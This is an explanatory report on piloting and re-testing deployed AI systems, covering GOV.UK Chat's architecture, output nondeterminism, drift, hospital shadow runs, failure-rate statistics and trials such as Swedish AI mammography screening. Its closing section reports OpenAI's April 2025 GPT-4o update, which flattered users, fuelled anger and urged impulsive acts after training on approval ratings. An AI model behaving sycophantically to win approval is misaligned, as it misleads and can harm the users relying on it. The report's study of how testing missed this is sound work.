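# Pilots and periodic re-testing of deployed AI systems

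## What is deployed, and what "behaving as expected" means

Organisations that adopt an artificial intelligence (AI) system often begin with a pilot, in which a limited group uses the system on real work for a limited time. The organisation then decides whether and how to roll it out. Once the system is in general use, the organisation can re-test it by repeating a defined test and comparing the results with earlier ones. Both practices apply to very different technologies. A hospital model that turns patients' records into risk scores may keep the same formula for years while the patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping around it change. With a hosted language model, which generates text on a provider's servers, the provider can also change the model itself.

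In either case, a test result applies to the whole deployed system, not just the model. The system is everything that shapes the output users get: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its standing instructions, filters, document retrieval, tools, request routing and the hardware that runs it all.

### One question through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about official guidance, is a good example because its operators have described it in some detail. In *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) documented the version then on trial. The Government Digital Service, which builds the chatbot, explained the design in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) as it opened the service to all users of the government's app.

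Suppose someone asks how to apply for a tax reference number. Software first rejects the question if it contains anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a card number. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4, from the US company Anthropic, in the version that DSIT described) then classifies the question. This step, called routing, determines how the system treats a greeting, a request for personal advice or a genuine question about guidance. For a genuine question, the system searches an index of about 100,000 web pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages, for text close in meaning. It sends the best matches to the model with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), which requires answers based only on that guidance. A language model then checks the draft answer's tone and quality and looks for advice that the chatbot should not give. The user sees the reply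 after these checks, with links to the source pages.

The model's name can stay the same while every other part of this path changes. DSIT's record identifies the model by a dated snapshot, which points to one fixed version. But the search index takes in guidance as departments publish or revise it, so a civil servant who rewrites a page on housing costs changes the deployed system, probably without realising it. The Government Digital Service also revised the system prompt, the routing and the retrieval as it learned from its pilots.

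Providers also change the layers they control. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company periodically updates the instructions in its Claude apps, and that these updates do not apply to its API (application programming interface, which other software uses to send requests to the model). An organisation whose staff use the app and whose software uses the API therefore has two deployed systems under one model name. Filters can change even faster. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a policy that covertly limited its use for AI research, and abandoned the policy within days after a backlash, Fortune (2026) reported. Automated checks still screen every request to the Fable models and may pass some to a less capable model. Anthropic intends users to see when this happens, and has kept revising the checks since launch. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article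 from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may also put a new version of a model behind an old name, so the name does not guarantee the weights.

The layers around a model may affect its accuracy. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine standard tests, five times each, to seven chat products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the closest matching model in each provider's API. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat products on average, and the gap reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests nor changing the sampling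 settings closed the accuracy gap. The researchers divided the path from question to reply into nine layers, but they could not observe the serving hardware or confirm the exact weights from outside, so part of the gap may come from different models under matching names. Either way, a score from the API is weak evidence about the product that a buyer's staff open in a browser.

### A specification and a baseline

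Before anyone can check that a system behaves as expected, someone must write down what to expect. A specification is a written set of requirements. For example, the Government Digital Service settled on six criteria for its chatbot: answers should stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, be factually accurate, be complete, be consistent, and not embarrass the government. A baseline is the set of test results recorded when the organisation approved the system. In the rest of this report, "expected behaviour" means the specification and the baseline together.

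Suppose a council's benefits-advice assistant works from a store of leaflets. At approval, it correctly told carers that they could earn £150 a week without losing an allowance. In April the limit rises to £160, but nobody replaces the leaflet and the assistant keeps answering £150. Its answer still matches the baseline but now breaks the specification, which requires facts to agree with current guidance. A baseline can also preserve a fault that was there from the start, since "a system can repeat the same wrong answer" (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026, *Same Feedback, Different Answer*).

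A specification alone has the opposite problem, because it can miss a change that breaks something. Suppose the council moves to a better model, which answers "£160 a week, after tax" where the old one gave a bare number. The answer is better, but the council's software had been copying the number into a form, and the form rejects the new text. Nobody had put the format into the specification because nobody had noticed that anything depended on it. GOV.UK Chat has its model return answers in JSON, a structured format with labelled fields for other software to read. Renaming a field there could do similar damage even if every sentence in the answer were correct.

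Averages also hide losses. Wang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant through the API. The score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking, rose from 67.6 to 82.0. The score on WinoGrande fell from 94.4 to 85.4, and the score on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 88.3 to 81.7. The mean over all nine tests fell by only 1.3 points, from 86.0 to 84.7. Both versions would have met a specification that required an average of 80, and an organisation would have needed a baseline for each test to see that the task it cared about had got worse.

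### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model can give different replies to the same question even when it has not been updated, which makes it harder to compare its behavior with a baseline.

A language model builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

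*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. *T* is the temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. When the temperature is set to zero, the software takes the top candidate, so the randomness should disappear.

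In practice some variation remains, and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced it mainly to batching. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A shared server processes many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This can shift the scores of candidate words very slightly. When two candidates are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

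The laboratory asked one open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a job in a separate trial with a smaller model. Customers of a hosted service usually cannot make that change. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that outputs still varied at temperature zero in a test on medical notes using Amazon's Bedrock, the service that hosts GOV.UK Chat's model. The interface used in that test offered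 no way to fix the random seed.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) directly measured how much wording varies when a prompt is repeated. The study ran prompts up to 30 times on two small models and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. Perfect repetition over 30 runs would score 0.03, since even one answer counts as distinct. At temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24, or about seven different answers in 30 runs, and llama3.1-8b scored 0.09, or about three. At temperature 0.7 both models scored 0.99, so nearly every run produced new text. Nicholson ran the Llama model on a single chip, one request at a time, so other users' traffic cannot explain its variation, but the experiment did not identify the cause. The measure also counts a harmless paraphrase as a new answer, and both models are old, so the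 figures are better evidence that variation persists at temperature zero than of how much current products vary.

Correctness varies less than wording. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% of the time in the chat products. At those rates, roughly three to five answers in a 100-question test will switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, even if nothing has changed. Total scores are steadier because switches in opposite directions partly cancel out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a study of exam questions on a project-management method, repeated its full test five times for each combination of model and prompt, and the scores had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

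A model can give very different answers when it repeats the same open-ended task. Bagal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and the same questions ten times, and matched the themes in its answers by meaning, so that paraphrases counted as agreement. On a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no themes in common), the average difference between two answers was 0.765, which is roughly one shared theme between two lists of five. The average fell to 0.104 when the same model worked from categories already stored for each comment, so most of the instability came from the design of the system around the model.

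A single changed answer therefore does not show whether the system has changed. If testers ask the same question many times before and after a suspected change, a difference in how often each answer appears can be evidence that the system has changed.

### Variation, regression and drift

Three different situations can look alike to someone reading one bad answer from the council's assistant. Suppose the assistant should always mention that the earnings limit applies after tax, but at approval it left this out in 2 of 100 runs.

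- **Ordinary variation:** this month it leaves the condition out in 3 of 100 runs. Which replies are faulty differs from day to day, but the rate has hardly moved.
- **Regression:** someone shortens the system prompt to get briefer replies, and the omission rate rises to 30 in 100. The system has got worse at something it previously did acceptably.
- **Drift:** the limit goes up in April and the leaflet does not, so the correct answer has moved away from the assistant's answer. Drift covers any change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers, so a wave of questions about a new benefit would count too.

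The labels can overlap, since a provider that adjusts a model in small steps may cause both drift in its outputs and regressions. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. Restoring the old system prompt fixes the regression but does nothing about the April increase, because the earlier version is just as out of date. With ordinary variation there is no change to undo, although a council might reasonably decide that 2 wrong answers in 100 was already too many.

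### The case for testing after launch

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the general argument in March 2026, in its publication AI 800-4. There Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is in "at least partial working operation". A pilot on real work already meets that definition. Their reasoning comes down to this:

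1. Developers run most pre-launch tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use.
2. The same input can produce different outputs, and users bring inputs and habits that testers did not foresee.
3. Systems and their surroundings go on changing after launch.
4. So a pass before launch does not establish that a system will behave as expected later, and an organisation that needs to know must measure again.

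An organisation could try to avoid the third premise by fixing the model version and freezing every layer it controls. This would remove many causes of regression, but not all. The council's assistant went wrong because its leaflets stayed frozen while the rules changed, and an index that is updated as the rules change, like GOV.UK Chat's, is designed not to be frozen. To that extent, the argument seems sound. It does not settle how often to test or whether a given test is worth running, and Rao and colleagues list the right frequency among their open questions.

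They sort monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply them to the benefits assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of correct answers on a fixed question set |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether claimants understand the replies |
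| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to make it ignore its instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Handling of personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether more eligible people claim |

Re-testing belongs mostly to functionality, though a filter change could call for a new look at security or compliance.

The publication draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The results are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they cannot show how often deployed systems go wrong because nobody measured that.

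Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology as still "nascent". They report basic difficulties under functionality. Practitioners want to know how to set a baseline and how large a departure from it should trigger a review. They also struggle to detect drift, and they often lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, because in live use these can arrive late, cost a lot or never come.

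## What a pilot is and how to design one

Monitoring in live use often lacks reliable correct answers to check the system's output against. These are easier to collect in a pilot because the group is small and its members usually know the work well enough to recognise a bad answer. But a pilot makes sense only while the decision it informs is still open. If managers have already decided to give the system to everyone, the small group is only the first stage of a rollout.

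*Piloting digital technologies in a health or care service*, from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), suggests that health services run a pilot when there is little evidence from settings like their own. It also gives more modest reasons, such as finding technical problems before going live and working out how to monitor the technology afterwards.

### How a pilot differs from other trials

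People use "pilot" for anything from a sales presentation to a clinical trial. The table distinguishes seven kinds of trial by who is harmed if the system makes a mistake, what the results are compared with, and what they can establish.

| Kind of trial | Who is exposed to errors | Compared with | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a developer or seller shows chosen cases | Nobody | Usually nothing | The system can do the task at least once |
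| Benchmark test: the system answers a fixed set of questions | Nobody | Known answers and other systems' scores | Accuracy on those questions |
| Shadow run: the system processes live cases, but nobody acts on its outputs | Nobody directly | What staff decided or what happened later | Accuracy on current cases, and whether the right data reach the system |
| Pilot: a limited group uses the system on real work for a limited time | The group and the people it serves | Ideally, similar work without the system | Whether the system is useful and workable in this setting |
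| Canary release: a small share of live traffic goes to a new version before the rest | Users in that share | The old version, still running | Whether the new version has frequent faults that show up quickly |
| A/B test: chance assigns users to one of two versions | Users of both versions | The other version | Which version does better on the chosen measure |
| Randomised trial: chance assigns people or sites to the system or to usual practice | Everyone who takes part | Usual practice | Whether the system makes outcomes better or worse |

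Pilots, A/B tests and randomised trials overlap. Statistically, an A/B test is a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets which version and so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. In practice, the two differ mostly by custom. Software companies tend to run A/B tests for days or weeks and count clicks or ratings, while medical researchers may follow patients for years. Clicks and ratings can favour a worse product, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. A pilot can also use random assignment, which usually improves it.

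A canary release mainly limits damage. If a service handles a million conversations a day, a 1% canary still exposes 10,000 of them to the new version on the first day, but a serious fault in that version doesn't affect the other 990,000.

Organisations can run several of these trials in sequence. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends starting with a shadow run to check the data, the timing and the number of alerts. It then recommends a pilot to see whether clinicians understand the tool and why they overrule it, followed by a study with a comparison group to measure what happens to patients.

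### Shadow runs in three hospital systems

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow run at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that revealed a complete failure before it could affect a patient. The model examined ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicted which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, it had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients, while the clinical team treated those patients without seeing its predictions. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

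The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the same model's AUROC to 0.84. After retraining on both collections, the team ran a second shadow run on 711 kidneys, and the AUROC was 0.92. The earlier test could not have caught this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

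Most drops are smaller. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay more than three days. Its accuracy was 88% on the test set and 77.6% in a six-month shadow run of 1,052 admissions. They call the two results consistent, which seems generous because the error rate rose from 12% to about 22%.

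A shadow run can also help an organisation choose settings. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester wanted software to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, and had to decide which of the 124 findings it could report should count as suspicious. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran the software in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested over two months, and on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. A list of 18 findings would have prioritised 11% of the new X-rays and caught 91% of the known cancers. A list of 41 would have caught 97% of the cancers but prioritised 38% of the new X-rays. Clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 96% and prioritised 22%.

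Those workload figures are reliable because the team counted them directly. The accuracy figures are weaker. Two months was too short to learn which of the new patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did. The older cases included only cancers where the original report described an abnormality, so the team could not use them to test whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The team also included an employee of the software's supplier.

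These weaknesses are common. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 shadow runs in articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patient. No formal guidelines exist for shadow runs. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto study, would like the runs to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

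Even a well-checked shadow run doesn't test how staff act on the system's outputs, because the outputs are hidden from them. Staff might ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one, and finding out whether they do requires having people use the system.

### Designing the pilot

NICE advises that a pilot should have a defined scope, a plan for collecting data, clear criteria for success or failure, start and finish dates, and agreed roles for the buyer and the developer. Suppose the council's advisers will use its benefits-advice assistant to draft replies to claimants.

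The council should begin by stating the decision the pilot will inform, such as whether to extend the assistant from one office to all eight in January, and with what changes. Evidence can settle a question this specific, and the designers can use it to work out what to measure. "Is AI useful for us?" is too vague for any pilot to answer. Someone must also have the authority to reject the extension.

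The next step is to choose the users and cases. If only enthusiasts take part, the results may not apply to other advisers. The council could include every adviser in one office and take enquiries in the order they arrive, as the Manchester trusts did with X-rays. Rare cases need separate tests. If 2% of enquiries concern an unusual benefit, a sample of 500 will include only about ten such enquiries, so the council should add prepared test questions on that benefit.

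The council needs a comparison group to tell whether any improvement came from the assistant. Replies might get faster in October because fewer people write in. The simplest way to create a comparison group is to choose at random which enquiries advisers answer with the assistant and which they answer without it, during the same weeks. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments to think about evaluation as early as possible. It favours randomised trials for new AI products, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI's impact*, but does not cover how to test a tool's accuracy or safety, which a pilot must also do.

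The council therefore needs to measure both benefit and harm, without combining them into one score. One benefit would be minutes saved per enquiry. The harms should include wrong advice that costs a claimant money, counted separately from clumsy wording. The tool's popularity is a poor substitute for either measure. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 64% of 28 doctors used a language model every day. That is good evidence that doctors will use such a tool, but the study was not designed to measure whether patients did better.

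The number of cases needed should determine how long a pilot runs. Suppose advisers working alone give wrong advice in 6% of replies, and the council hopes the assistant will cut this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the council needs about 750 enquiries in each group. At 50 enquiries a day in total, that takes 30 working days. The pilot's dates matter too, because a pilot that runs from September to November can't test how the assistant handles rule changes that arrive in April.

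While the pilot runs, an adviser should check every draft before it goes out. This protects claimants, but the results will then describe the assistant and the adviser together. If the council later lets the assistant reply on its own, it will be using a system that the pilot did not test. The council should therefore keep both the draft and the corrected reply, and score them separately. An adviser who has just read a fluent draft may also miss its mistakes, so for a sample of enquiries a second adviser should write an answer without seeing the draft.

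A stopping rule states what would end the pilot early. For the worst errors, such as telling an eligible person not to claim, one case may be enough to pause and investigate. For ordinary errors, the council could stop the pilot if seven or more of the first 100 drafts are wrong. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% would trigger this rule about 3% of the time, and one with an error rate of 10% would trigger it about 88% of the time. The council should also decide beforehand how often to check the results, since every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* also recommends fixing such limits before launch and suspending the system if its performance falls outside them.

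The pass marks should also be written down before anyone sees a result. Afterwards, the people who bought the system or spent months installing it will find reasons to accept a disappointing number. The Toronto clinicians set a target of catching 90% of obstructed kidneys (90% sensitivity) because missing one would be especially harmful. *Accelerating health system innovation* explains that teams at Duke University's health system set targets relative to standard practice before they build a model. A pass mark should also allow for chance. If the council requires 95% of drafts to be correct and 96 out of 100 are, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99%, so the council has not yet shown that the assistant meets the requirement.

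### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

Suppose the pilot ends with no serious failure at all. How rare must such failures be?

If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

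*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If testers see no failures in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. With 3,000 conversations and no failures, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could have that rate and fail 1,000 times a day, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

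The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If checkers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The cases must also be independent and resemble real use, as Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 60 people hold 50 conversations each, and failures depend mainly on how a person phrases things, the pilot has closer to 60 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound would be about 5%.

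Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change our estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, and both seem equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. A test of this size is much more useful for common failures, since 299 clean prompts are enough to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1%.

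Targeted testing is a way around these numbers. In Kaur's example, a procedure makes an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one attempt produces no failure, that is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in an ordinary test, where the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. The figures are illustrative, and testers can target only weaknesses that someone has thought of. Still, for rare and serious failures, a council would probably learn more from an afternoon of deliberately awkward questions than from another month of routine enquiries.

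### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nine applications were in full production, seven were available to limited groups of users and one was still in testing. The rules required an outside tester to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model.

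The pilot was mainly a trial of testing methods. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so it offers no evidence on how many applications worked well. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the pilot over two to four weeks. Most testers used a few hundred cases, which by the rule of three cannot rule out a failure rate of around 1%, even if no failures are found. Two testers used tens or even hundreds of thousands. The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, reported for 13 of the 17 applications.

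Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended when patients should return for checks. Its tester, Softserve, compared the final recommendations with a specialist's and added two checks inside the process. One compared the facts the model extracted with the correct facts. The other worked out what the official guideline would recommend from those facts. If a recommendation is wrong, these checks can show whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The foundation also warns that a general score for summaries may give every statement equal weight, even though a summary of a colonoscopy report could be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps.

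It is easy to underestimate how many prompts are needed to catch a rare failure. A guest article in the same publication, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number needed to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, at about 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is actually 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

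### The Swedish mammography trial

Few AI systems reach a randomised trial. Only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). The best-known exception is in breast screening, where the most important harm, a missed cancer, is rare and takes years to appear.

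*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with AI support. The software determined whether each examination needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot cancers. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

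The researchers tested whether screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it, and their protocol set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, screening with AI narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

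Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women had already checked that detection was not falling. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

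A typical pilot would have been too small to answer the main question. With 1,000 women in each group, the researchers would have expected only one or two interval cancers per group.

### The cost of waiting

Piloting a system this way is slow. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first enrolment to the full results, and it tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, as Hall (2026) noted in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A language model can be released and retired in much less time. During the trial, half the women had their mammograms read without AI, which misses more cancers at screening according to the trial's figures. A shadow run withholds even more of the benefit, because nobody acts on any of the system's correct warnings.

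Many organisations seem unwilling to wait for an assessment before deploying AI. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* looked at 58 uses of the DeepSeek model in Chinese hospitals and found clear mention of a pre-deployment assessment in only 21. Some of the others may have been assessed without this being reported.

The objection to withholding a system is strongest when good evidence already shows a large benefit. In 2021 nobody knew whether AI would help the Swedish women. It might have missed more cancers, in which case withholding it would have protected women from those errors.

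An organisation can reduce the cost of a pilot by measuring an AI system's effects while expanding its use. Suppose a council draws lots for the order in which its eight offices receive an AI assistant, with two starting each month. In the second month, four offices have the assistant and four do not, so the council can compare them under the same rules and workload. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. It needs the same measures and pass marks as any other pilot, and the council must be prepared to halt the expansion. It also leaves little time to detect harms that develop slowly, because by the fourth month every office has the assistant and there is no comparison group left.

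The size of each expansion also matters. If a stage of *n* cases produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. A system failing at that rate would produce about 30 failures in a next stage ten times as large, whatever the value of *n*, and about six in one twice as large. An organisation that fears a serious error should therefore expand in smaller steps and check each stage before starting the next.

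## When a good pilot result fails to predict behaviour after rollout

An organisation that expands in stages still has to assume that the results of one stage tell it something about the next. The usual reasoning is "it worked in the pilot, so it will work in use", which depends on five premises:

1. The users and cases in the pilot resemble the later ones.
2. The pilot's measures capture what matters.
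3. The pilot lasts long enough for novelty to fade and for people to start relying on the system.
4. The system that goes into general use is the one that people piloted.
5. The system behaves the same when it can recognise a test.

If any of these is false, later results can be better or worse than the pilot's. For example, a tool that staff have not yet learned to use may do badly in a short pilot and well a year later.

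### Later users and cases

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. At the end of January 2025, Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks patient records in the background during visits. Each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but may reject the tool's advice.

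*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Clinicians at each clinic were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and the study covered 57 with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. From March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. These percentages are rough, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, but its interest is less likely to have shaped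 the ratings because the doctors did not know which visits involved the tool.

The clinicians in the study were picked at random, so the rest of Penda's staff should resemble them, but the visits studied are less representative. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, by applying the study's rate to 400,000 yearly visits. That total seems to include every kind of visit, since the clinics recorded 87,931 in the study's 79 days. But the study excluded about a third of those because of their type, including dental care, routine baby checks and requests for over-the-counter medicines. Nobody measured whether the tool prevents errors in those visits. Counting only the kinds of visit that the doctors rated would give an estimate of about 14,000.

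Other clinics may differ more. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier set of automated reminders had helped raise its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A network with weaker routines might have more errors to prevent, but fewer managers with time to coach staff on the tool. We cannot tell from Penda's results which would matter more.

If only the mix of cases will change, an organisation can correct its forecast with a weighted average:

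expected error rate = Σₖ (share of case type *k* after rollout × error rate for type *k* in the pilot)

Suppose the council's benefits assistant gives wrong advice on 2% of simple enquiries and 12% of complex ones. In a pilot office where 80% of enquiries are simple, the overall error rate is 4%. In an office where half are complex, it would be 7%. Adjusting for the mix of enquiries in this way cannot account for a type that never came up in the pilot. To test the assistant on that type, the council could use prepared questions and also expand early to an office that gets many such enquiries.

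### What the measures leave out

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's usual checks, which the update had been through. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. They also ran safety tests, which concentrated on harm by malicious users. Experienced testers talked with the model freely, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use.

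Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time but had no launch test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

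OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal data for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

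OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it. The A/B test was unlikely to detect it, because that test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval tends to score well when approval is the measure. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

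The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the vibe checks. That is easier to see afterwards, since testers may dislike any change of tone, and a company that blocked every update over a vague complaint would probably block many good ones. It could instead delay the launch while someone investigates the complaint, which in this case might have led to a sycophancy test. OpenAI has since added such tests and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good.

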